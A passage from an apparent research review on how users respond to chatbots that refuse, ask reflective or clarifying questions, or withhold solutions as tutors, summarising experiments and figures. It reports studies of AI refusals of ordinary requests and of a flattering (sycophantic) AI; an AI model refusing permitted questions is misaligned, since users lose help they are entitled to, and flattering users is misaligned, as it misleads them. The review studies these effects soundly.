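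Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. When the chatbot refused twice, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be due to chance. Even at its best, an explained refusal scored about a point lower than a false answer.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may take an occasional refusal for caution but frequent refusals for incompetence. A simpler possibility is that the reasons sounded formulaic when repeated. The AI had only two stock reasons, so people who met two refusals saw each reason once, and those who met four saw each twice. Pasch's voters were also harder on ethical refusals that were short and had little to do with the request. Four refusals might have been received as well as two if each had given a specific reason. Nahar and colleagues asked the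 questions in random order and did not analyse how reactions changed along the way, so their data can't show whether people became less accepting of the reasons as they went on.

According to Siegel and Rosenberg's idea of a reactive spiral, each refusal makes people more sensitive to the next. People who were given no reasons showed no sign of this, and rated refusals almost identically whether they received two or four. But their ratings were so close to the minimum that they had little room to fall, and four refusals in 18 exchanges may be too few to start a spiral.

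### Effects on the system's other answers and its reputation

Nahar and colleagues did not find that refusing some questions made an AI's other answers more credible, as it might if users assumed the AI answers only when it is sure. Accuracy ratings for true answers were similar across all five groups, as were ratings for false answers. People also did not think the AI was more confident in its answers if it had refused another question.

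The groups' ratings of the system as a whole did not differ reliably either. People strongly disliked individual refusals but did not hold them against the system, at least when it answered 14 or more of 18 questions.

This is a much milder reaction than in Chatbot Arena, where refusals nearly always failed to win. Several differences could explain the gap. Pasch's figures concern single responses, and ethical refusals seem to annoy people more than refusals for lack of information. Comparison probably matters too, as it did for Kassirer and colleagues' doctors. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could see another model's response to the same request, while Nahar and colleagues' participants had nothing to compare the refusal with. People using one chatbot may therefore tolerate a refusal that would make them switch if they had two open.

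### People who want a definite answer

People differ in their need for cognitive closure, which is psychologists' term for a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." In earlier research that they review, people with a high need for closure consulted less information before deciding and resisted new information more once they had formed a view.

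The difference in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about 1.9 points regardless of participants' need for closure, but the trait was related to how they rated the system as a whole. Participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the average) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the ones that did. Those with a low need for closure rated it slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps everyone dislikes being left without an answer and only some people consider it a fault in the system, but the researchers did not ask participants how they chose their overall ratings.

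People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with a difference of 0.93 points for people with a low need. The users who most dislike a cautious system would therefore be slightly more likely to be misled when a system gives false answers.

If the earlier research applies to chatbots, someone with a high need for closure who can't get a verdict on the job from one will probably accept the first definite answer that another source provides, and then be hard to talk out of it. Nahar and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so this remains a prediction. They did find that giving reasons made the most difference to such people's general opinion of AI refusals, while people with a low need for closure thought much the same of refusals with or without reasons.

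### What users do after a refusal

Annoyed participants in the two experiments could not leave or ask another source. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could, but Pasch analysed only their votes, each on a single pair of responses, so these results are only weak evidence of who would comply, leave or turn to another source.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 79% of those conversations the user tried to get past it, most often by correcting a misunderstanding or supplying missing material, and in 22% the user reworded or reframed the request.

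After a refusal, some users pressured the chatbot by stressing urgency, appealing to the matter's emotional importance, or claiming to have the authority to ask. Reactance theory would predict this from people who still think they can get the answer, although people who badly need it would do the same. In other conversations, users dropped the subject without comment and asked about something unrelated.

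Shao and colleagues do not report how common either reaction was after refusals. Most of the friction came from vague requests and the model's errors or limitations, so the 79% figure can't be read as the share of users who push back against a refusal. The records also omit anyone who closed the window and took the question elsewhere, so users may look more loyal than they are.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses the term "interactional dead end" for an exchange in which the chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word while the user escalates or stops. It recommends following a refusal with something else, such as acknowledging the user's point of view or suggesting a next step. The four refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were responses to four different questions, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when they repeat a question and get the same reply.

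Because most requests in this research concerned facts or sensitive content, the chatbots could cite missing information or possible harm when they refused. Neither reason is convincing when someone asks whether to take a job in another city. The chatbot could more plausibly say that it doesn't know how much the user would mind living far from family, but the user can tell it in one sentence and will then expect a recommendation.

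## AI that asks reflective questions in place of a verdict

A chatbot that won't say whether a user should take a job could ask, "Which would you regret more in five years, going or staying?" Developers who prefer such a question to a refusal usually hope that users will think harder and depend less on the system. The experiments that support this hope used rather different questions. In some, the question made the AI's opinion obvious, and in others the AI also gave its answer.

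### An explanation turned into a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. (The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210.) An AI system asked some participants a question about the reasoning and gave some its verdict and the reason for it (a causal explanation). Others got no feedback.

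Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, shows one of the statements. It claims that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, and offers as evidence that Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. (The resulting Act is in fact still in force, but participants were judging the logic.) The question below is close to the one the AI asked, and the explanation is constructed to show the same point in the other form:

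| Form | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Question | If one British bill did not produce equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could? |
| Explanation | This argument is invalid, because the failure of one British bill doesn't show that every other government action would fail. |

People who got questions recognised flawed statements more often than people who got explanations or no feedback. The AI was always correct, so people who accepted a flawed statement after an explanation had ignored or misunderstood it. Perhaps they disliked being corrected on a divisive topic, or perhaps people skim explanations but stop to answer questions.

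The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for a claim that violent video games cause aggression, which cited a player who stabbed another after losing a game. Half of participants accepted the reasoning when it was presented as a statement, while 70% spotted the overgeneralisation when the AI asked whether one aggressive player meant that all players would be aggressive. If everyone who didn't accept the statement had spotted the flaw, that is a rise from 50% to 70%. But this is a single item, and the magazine doesn't make clear whether the first group had also seen an explanation.

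A higher score on flawed statements could also mean that the questions made people more suspicious of every argument. Someone who called everything invalid would catch all the flawed statements but also reject all the sound ones. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. Its 18 participants read an online forum with a browser extension that used a language model to detect fallacies and suggest searches. They became more attentive to the comments, but also more cynical about them.

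Danry and colleagues' AI never said "invalid", but its meaning was hard to miss because "does it follow that no other government action could?" clearly implies the answer no. Participants could also confirm that answer by thinking for a few seconds. A question like "Which would you regret more?" implies no answer, and an hour's thought may not produce one. The experiment therefore shows that people may accept a point more readily when they have to finish the reasoning themselves, but it doesn't show that they do well when the question implies no answer.

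According to MIT Media Lab, the questions also made participants keener to check the information against other sources. If chatbot users react the same way, a reflective question could send them elsewhere because they have started to doubt the answer they had, whereas users who are refused leave because they still need one. Someone who leaves to look up rents after the chatbot asks "Do you know what a flat there costs?" is doing what the question prompted, but the chatbot's logs would look the same if they had left in annoyance. People may also say they want to check and then not do it.

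### An AI that comments on the user's plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision more like the one about the job, because it had no single right answer. The 21 participants, most with investing experience, each built a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. They chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares traded like a single share. After a first round without help, each participant revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants built on the language model GPT-4o.

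When participants pressed a button, RecommendAI named funds to add or remove. ExtendAI had participants write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with comments inserted in bold. The comments pointed out gaps, such as two funds that overlapped. The researchers had instructed the model not to recommend particular funds, so ExtendAI withheld an answer that the same model could easily have given.

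| Result | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Mental workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Participants confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Participants satisfied after seeing how it turned out | 43% | 67% |
| Participants who got new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Participants who found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
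| Participants who would use such an assistant in real life | 86% | 76% |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, mainly because participants spread their money more evenly across countries. The evidence is weak because the number of countries participants added varied so much that a difference of 0.7 means little, and the balance across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. Only two more of the 21 participants found ExtendAI helpful than RecommendAI.

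With RecommendAI, 18 people were confident, but only 9 were satisfied once they saw the results. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. ExtendAI users had worked out their own plans, so they may have understood the risks better. They may also have been reluctant to criticise a plan they had spent eight minutes writing, whereas people who had followed RecommendAI could blame it.

ExtendAI took twice as long to use but scored only slightly higher for mental workload, and nearly half of the participants preferred it (10 against 11). So a system that withholds its verdict doesn't necessarily drive people away, at least when it gives them specific comments on what they have written. But the researchers recruited largely through their contacts, most participants were experienced, and some liked making investment decisions, so someone who dreads deciding about a job may be less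 patient.

Participants who disliked RecommendAI felt that it left them out of the decision or that they couldn't check its reasoning. One called its advice a "black-box solution coming from nowhere", and another admitted following it without much thought. With ExtendAI, some complained about the typing, which one person found "just annoying", and about the difficulty of putting a half-formed strategy into words. The more serious objection was that its comments were too general to act on. One participant typed out a whole plan hoping for new ideas and "only got a comment on this".

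Several people also said that ExtendAI mostly confirmed what they already thought. One was looking for sentences that supported the strategy, and another recognised that confirmation could make a person overconfident. A chatbot that only responds to the user's own reasoning may leave a poor plan unchanged and make the user more confident in it.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Researchers have more often tested a milder intervention called a cognitive forcing function, in which the AI gives its answer but the person has to stop or think first. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

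Some versions of the system showed participants the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the others, participants first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own decision, depending on the version. Judge-advisor studies usually have participants make their own decision first. The analysis covered 199 people.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to stop and think first. The second group also picked the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time against 8%. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so stopping to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the two groups with AI scored almost the same (57% and 56%), so people who had to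 stop first probably also rejected some good advice.

The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, only weakly support the trade-off that later papers often describe, in which the designs that work best are the ones people like least. People found the system more complex when they had to stop first (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both of these differences. Everyone in the experiment could still get the answer within about half a minute, unlike a user whose request is refused.

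In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced questions on longer generative AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the resulting draft, and rated whether these were ready to use. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which also affected the draft.

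Before giving a final rating, one group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another group had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task more mentally demanding. Combining the two kinds of question may not have helped and may even have done harm. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful than the one about assumptions, so a developer who chose by user ratings would pick the less effective question. Ratings were also a poor guide to influence in Rahman and colleagues' experiment with investment advice.

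*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three interventions meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition"). A system can make such people wait or answer a question, but it can't make them think about it. They may also be the most likely to ask a chatbot for a quick verdict. If so, reflective questions would be least effective for the chatbot's most reliant users.

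The kind of question also matters. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions made people accept more of the AI's responses unchanged, including faulty ones. People who have told an assistant what they need may assume it has taken everything into account, whereas a question about the AI's assumptions draws attention to its possible mistakes.

### What specialists wanted from a question

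People who know a subject well may find reflective questions pointless. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, describe interviews with six spine clinicians about a prototype that displays questions beside its predictions for patients with chronic low back pain. The prototype imitates a system that the clinicians already used, which estimates how likely each treatment is to succeed. In the example case, the five questions concerned:

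- whether it mattered that the patient, aged 47, was close to a warning threshold of 50
- when and where on the spine the patient had already had surgery
- how confident the clinician was
- whether the prediction had changed the clinician's first judgement, and why
- whether the patient, who did not expect to recover, could come to expect it

The clinicians generally thought these questions would do little to help them reflect on their decisions. They already routinely asked about earlier operations, and they considered the patient's age less important. They did see some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a tiring day, or for teaching inexperienced colleagues how the system works. For instance, a past operation lowers the system's estimate for surgery, even if it was 20 years ago and hardly matters any more.

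Six interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are, and the clinicians judged a prototype without using it with patients. The researchers had fixed the five types of question in advance, so the clinicians weren't judging questions from a language model. Fischer and colleagues are also developing a method in which a language model writes the questions. A few of its questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the patient data. A clinician might miss such a mistake, since people usually check whether an answer is true but don't check a question in the same way.

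The clinicians' comments yielded five features of a useful question: it fits the case, raises something the person doesn't routinely consider, can be answered and acted on, comes at the right time, and doesn't demand too much effort. "Which would you regret more in five years?" is weak partly because it could be asked about almost any decision. Most people who are thinking of moving have also already wondered about regret, and the user can't find out the answer. "Does the contract say who pays if they cancel the job after you've moved?" is much better, because the user may not have thought of it and can check before Friday.

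Timing also mattered to the investors in the experiment by Reicherts and colleagues. Those who were still making up their minds found ExtendAI's comments useful, while those with a detailed plan gained little. By contrast, some people felt that RecommendAI's advice arrived before they had had a chance to think. A chatbot can't see how far a user has got in deciding, but it could ask, or judge from whether the message contains any reasons.

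### How a question can carry advice

A reflective question can push the user toward one answer without stating it. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job that requires moving, and the chatbot replies, "Have you asked what your partner wants?" The question implies that the partner's wishes should count and that the user may have neglected them. If the user knows that the partner would hate to leave, the question works much like "I'd be careful about going," but it favours taking the job if the partner has longed to move for years.

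A question can carry advice in several ways:

- It can pick out one consideration from many. A chatbot that asks about the partner, the children's school and elderly parents, but never about salary or promotion, makes a case for staying.
- Its wording can assume something. "How will you cope with being so far from your friends?" takes it for granted that the distance will be hard.
- It can expect a particular answer, as the question about the British bill did.
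- A fact can come with it. The clinicians' question about the patient's expectations included the information that a more hopeful patient would have a 46% chance of benefiting from surgery instead of 23%.

The last example shows that a question can come close to being a recommendation. A clinician who reads that encouraging the patient might double the estimated chance of success can easily infer that they should do it. That advice could also be bad, because a patient who becomes more hopeful after being encouraged may not do as well as patients who were hopeful all along.

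Users may not realise they can argue with a slanted question as they can with a recommendation. Reicherts and colleagues report that participants in the investment study often failed to notice how much ExtendAI had contributed to their thinking. A developer who replaces verdicts with questions to avoid influencing people could end up influencing them less, but in ways that are harder to see. The developer may not intend any slant, since a language model selects each question from thousands of possible ones.

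### Whether people keep the conclusions they reach themselves

Reflective questions could plausibly affect a person's final judgement in two ways. People who reach a conclusion by answering questions may regard it as their own and hold it more firmly than one they were given. Or they may give little weight to a source that doesn't give a verdict.

Experiments on self-persuasion, in which people change their minds by producing arguments themselves, support the first prediction. In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give talks in favour of assigned positions while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the position than the listeners did. The speakers had improvised more on those two topics, and in a second experiment King and Janis found that improvising a talk changed opinions more than reading one aloud. William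 Watts reported in 1967 that writing an argument and reading one had about the same effect at first, but that the writers had kept their new opinions better six weeks later.

Yaniv's point that people know their own reasons best may explain this. A user who has worked out why they would miss their family will remember those reasons when a friend urges them to go.

However, the speakers and writers knew which side to argue for. "What would you enjoy about living there?" also gives the user a side, and might make the job more attractive, while "Which would you regret more?" is neutral. Asked a neutral question, a user who already leans toward going will probably think of reasons to go and become more certain. If so, neutral questions have little effect on the average judgement but make people on both sides harder to persuade. This seems to have happened to some of the investors. One who strongly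 believed in a plan said that people in that position treat the assistant's comments as "noise", although the comments might not be.

The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. Kassirer and colleagues' participants thought advisers who made no recommendation were less helpful, and often less competent. The investors who found ExtendAI's comments vague tended to disregard them. But in Danry and colleagues' experiment, people did better with questions than with plain statements from an AI that was always right, so they can't have dismissed the questions just because the AI gave no verdict.

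The effect of a reflective question seems to depend on whether it contains something the user can use. If it points to a flaw or fact the user had missed, the user can accept the point without trusting the chatbot. If it contains nothing new, the user can rely only on the chatbot's reputation, which suffers when it won't give an opinion. If so, a recommendation will usually influence an undecided person more at first than a question will. A pointed question might have nearly as much influence, and its effect might last longer. A vague question should do little except strengthen the user's existing view.

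### Measuring a question's influence

Researchers can't calculate weight of advice for a question that states no position, but they could estimate how much of a recommendation's influence the question retains. They would first need to know what position it implies. If a user asks whether to take a job, for example, researchers could show independent readers the user's description of the job and the chatbot's question, then ask them to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the chatbot seems to favour taking the job.

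Suppose a group of users have all said that their partners are reluctant to move, and rate the case for taking the job at 60 on average. Readers who see "Have you asked what your partner wants?" think that the chatbot would put it at about 20. The researchers then divide the users at random into three groups:

| What the group receives | Rating before | Rating after | Shift toward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
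| A minute to think, with no message | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Direct advice: "I'd put the case for going at 20 out of 100." | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| "Have you asked what your partner wants?" | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The first group moved 2 points without any help, so the researchers subtract 2 from the other shifts:

relative influence of the question = (10 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 8/16 = 0.5

The reflective question had half as much influence as the direct advice, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 0 would mean that the question had no more influence than a minute's thought, and a ratio of 1 that it worked as well as the advice. The ratio could be above 1 if people resisted the advice but not the question, or negative if the question moved them in the opposite direction from the advice. If the advice hardly moves anyone, the ratio would mean very little because its denominator would be close to zero.

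The researchers would also have to work out the implied position separately for each kind of user. If half the partners were keen to move and the other half reluctant, the question might raise one half's ratings by 8 points and lower the other's by 8. The average would stay the same, so the question would appear to have no influence.

The same ratio for the investors is also about 0.5, but the two percentages behind it measure different things. With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades they made had not been in their written plan, and with RecommendAI, 45% of their trades were ones it had suggested. Some people would have made the recommended trades anyway, since they said they had already thought of them. Some changes to the written plans may have been second thoughts unrelated to ExtendAI. The 23% also leaves out any planned trades that people dropped because of a comment. Reicherts and colleagues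 treat both figures only as rough indications.

To test whether people hold their own conclusions more firmly, the researchers could return a week later with a new adviser who argues for the job and rates it 80. Suppose the advice group is still at 42 and rises to 54, while the question group is still at 50 and rises to 53. The advice group would have given the new adviser a weight of 12/38, or about 0.32, and the question group 3/30, or 0.10. The question would then have changed people's ratings less than the advice did at first, but left people much harder to persuade afterwards.

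## AI that asks clarifying questions before it answers

Users who answer a clarifying question may get better advice, but in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, those who did also checked the advice less and accepted more of its mistakes.

### Choosing a smart lock

Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received each recommendation immediately. Each participant worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as renting a flat, buying a first car or choosing a smart lock.

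The lock scenario required a price that included a keypad, installation within a week, and access for a neighbour on eleven consecutive days to look after a cat. Participants read these requirements and pressed a button to send a ready-made request. The assistant might then ask those in the question group whether they would fit the lock themselves, at the risk of a door that sticks, or pay someone to do it. It might also ask whether they wanted a code that always works or one that works only after they approve that day's visit. In this version, the assistant asked nothing about the lock itself.

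About ten seconds later, the assistant wrote about 200 words, with one paragraph each on the lock, the fitting and the neighbour's access. If the participant had chosen to fit the lock themselves, the response recommended doing so. In one faulty version of that response, the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. In another, the fitting was fine but the keypad cost extra. Participants could spot either mistake by comparing the response with the requirements, which stayed on screen beside it. They then either accepted the whole response or marked paragraphs to change and wrote what they would ask for.

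Participants who answered no questions got the same kind of response, but the software chose at random which option to recommend. So someone who was happy to fit the lock themselves might be advised to hire a fitter.

### Quicker acceptance of good and bad advice

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
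| Responses that led to a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the response unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

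People who had answered questions accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct responses and 13 points more of the faulty ones, so they still distinguished the two about as well as the other group did. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one response in ten contained a mistake and people behaved the same way, the questions would lead people to use 13 or 14 more good recommendations unchanged for every 100 responses, and one more bad one, though the harm from that one could still outweigh the benefit of the others.

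General trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the groups, but 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final response more. Perhaps they trusted that response more without trusting the assistant more in general, or perhaps people are poor judges of what affects their trust.

### Mistakes in the part the assistant had asked about

The assistant asked about only two of the three parts of each decision, so Zheng and colleagues could compare mistakes in a part that a question had covered with mistakes elsewhere:

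| Location of the mistake | Accepted the whole response | Kept the faulty paragraph | Named the mistake in a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part, no questions asked | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Part that no question had covered | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| Part that a question had covered | 60% | 72% | 23% |

People who had answered questions were more lenient toward mistakes, but almost entirely in the parts they had just discussed. In other parts, they caught mistakes about as often as people who had answered no questions. A question about fitting therefore made it easier to miss that the bracket would arrive too late, even though the question had nothing to do with dates.

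The job question could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the job starts in July, and the user has said they can't start before September. The chatbot asks how long the contract is, is told two years, and recommends the job because two years is a short commitment. Because the advice uses their answer, the user may not notice that it ignores the conflict over the start date.

### Feeling understood, or getting a better fit

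In their explanation, Zheng and colleagues draw on research into conversational grounding, the process by which people establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. An assistant can do this by asking a question and visibly using the user's answer. The user may then treat that part of the task as settled, although the assistant has shown only that it registered a preference.

A simpler explanation is that the responses fitted people's preferences better. People who had answered questions got what they had chosen in two of the three paragraphs, while the others got random options in all three. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%, so better fit explains some of the extra acceptance. It might also hide mistakes, because a reader who confirms that the assistant followed their choice may stop reading there.

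People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check and had fewer requirements to keep track of, and the researchers think that better fit alone may not explain this. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because people who get random options have to check them against their own tastes as well as the requirements, so they do have more to track. People may also read faster when they have just thought about the options. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the explanations, but suspect that feeling understood and better fit both played a part.

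Other experiments that varied tailoring without clarifying questions have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues found that arguments framed around an investor's circumstances changed more rankings without raising trust, which resembles the pattern here. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found no such effect. Its 407 participants decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, and for half the participants it explained its points with analogies from their work or hobbies. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with or without the analogies. The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most.

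Tailoring may increase reliance only when it uses something relevant to the decision. An investor's circumstances are relevant to which shares to buy, and a preference for fitting a lock yourself is directly relevant to what to order, but an analogy from someone's hobby has no bearing on whether a city needs a flood budget.

There is separate evidence that feeling understood matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The gap between people's inclination to ask close friends or family for advice and their inclination to ask an AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this difference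 and perceived helpfulness for 48%, so the two explanations overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the difference. Wanting to ask an AI again is also different from accepting its mistakes.

Advice between friends may work similarly. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 Americans and 540 people in mainland China read a scenario in which a friend advised them. They rated the advice higher, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend had first offered emotional support and asked about the problem. Because the support and the questions came together, the questions may not explain the difference.

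A better test would separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a tailored response. One group could answer questions and get a random response, and another could get a response tailored to a questionnaire they had filled in a week before. If feeling understood makes people careless, the first group should check the response less, at least until they notice that it ignores their answers. If the fit of the response makes people careless, only the second group should check less.

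### Why reflective questions had the opposite effect

Danry and colleagues' questions helped people catch flawed arguments, and forced thinking made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Clarifying questions did the reverse, probably mainly because users can answer them without considering whether any recommendation is sound. For example, only the user knows whether they want to fit a lock themselves, but after they say so, the assistant still does the judging. When the assistant asks a reflective question, the user does at least some of the judging.

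Timing probably adds to the difference. Danry and colleagues' participants had the argument in front of them, so a question could direct their attention to its weak point. A question about fitting comes before the assistant has proposed anything, so it can't draw attention to a bracket that appears later. By the time the bracket appears, the user may think fitting has been dealt with.

A clarifying question also leads to a complete recommendation, which the user can accept in a second instead of finishing the decision alone.

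The purpose of the question is the most likely cause, because neither the early timing nor the verdict can be the whole explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing people to think worked even though it came before the AI's suggestion, which everyone then received. However, the experiments used such different tasks that only a direct comparison could settle this.

A chatbot could ask both kinds of question. Zheng and colleagues suggest following the recommendation with a question that makes the user check it against their requirements. After recommending the job, the chatbot might ask, "Does the start date work for you?" This could restore some of the scrutiny that the earlier questions removed, but the researchers did not test it.

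### When people stop answering

Participants in the lock experiment had to answer two multiple-choice questions to get their recommendation. Only 17% felt that answering took extra effort, but two such questions are a small burden, and people outside an experiment can leave instead of answering.

People searching for a product tolerated many more questions when their answers seemed to help the search. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) asked paid participants to find an assigned product by answering yes, no or not sure to questions about its features. After every answer the system showed its sixteen best guesses, and participants could stop at any point. For 53 people, the system corrected wrong answers without telling them. For another 48, it used their answers as given, 12% of which were wrong.

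| Result | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

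These people knew exactly what they were looking for and typically needed only four or five seconds per answer. Seven questions about a job offer would be much harder to answer, and the user would have no row of pictures showing that the chatbot was getting closer to what they needed.

A single irrelevant question can also do harm. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web on set topics, such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a bad one offered information about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Bad questions lowered both satisfaction and search performance. A good question afterwards partly offset the harm, but people did better and finished sooner when the system showed only good questions.

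People may ignore a clarifying question if they already have an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which people asked AI systems about their own health. In the first study, one system asked clarifying questions for at least four turns before it answered, and another answered immediately and then asked. Eight of the ten participants preferred to wait for the answer, and all ten answered the questions when they came first. One said the exchange was "like the way it would work if you talk to a doctor".

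In the next study, the system gave longer answers with questions at the end or buried in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025) found something similar among people searching for datasets. The chatbots put yes-or-no questions in 77 responses, mostly to offer more help, and participants answered 11 times. Users seem to reply more often when they have to do so to get an answer, so briefly withholding it may be the surest way to get the missing details.

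Failing to ask also causes problems for users. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed chat logs in which assistants asked for or offered clarification in only about 2% of their turns. Users often had to correct a misunderstanding or reword their request. Among people with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were new attempts, with the same chatbot, at something they had tried within the previous half hour.

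Whether clarifying questions keep people talking also depends on what they want to know. In Sayres and colleagues' last study, 130 people tried an ordinary chatbot and one that asked clarifying questions alongside a provisional answer. They found the questioning version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations with the questioning version were longer, averaging 5.0 turns against 3.3 with the ordinary one. For other health questions they were, if anything, shorter (3.4 against 4.4), though that difference could be due to chance. Details such as a recent infection can rule out causes of a symptom, but someone who only wants to know what a vaccine protects against has less reason to answer questions first.

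## Tutors that withhold the solution

In the lock experiment, the assistant's questions delayed the recommendation only briefly. An AI tutor may never give the solution, because students who copy it learn little. Most students know this and many have an upcoming exam, so they have more reason than other users to accept a withheld answer. Tutoring software logs students' messages, so researchers can see how they respond when it withholds the solution.

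### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports an autumn 2023 experiment that tested two tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems much like the practice ones. Practice and exam both counted toward their grades.

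The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had an ordinary chatbot that would solve a problem on request, and others had a tutor with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The rest had only their notes and textbook. The table adds the estimated effect of each tutor to the average score of the students without AI:

| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
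|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice but no better in the exam. Withholding the solution seems to have prevented the drop in exam scores without teaching students more than a textbook would.

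The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the message students most often sent the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent the same message ten times for each of 57 problems, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes in reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Students had probably copied the solutions without reading them, since studying the faulty ones should have led them to repeat the mistakes in the exam.

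Students with the hint tutor sent more messages per problem, and the number grew from session to session. They more often asked for help with a step or tried their own answer, and they never asked for the solution in a much larger share of conversations. The tutor asked to see their work, and many showed it.

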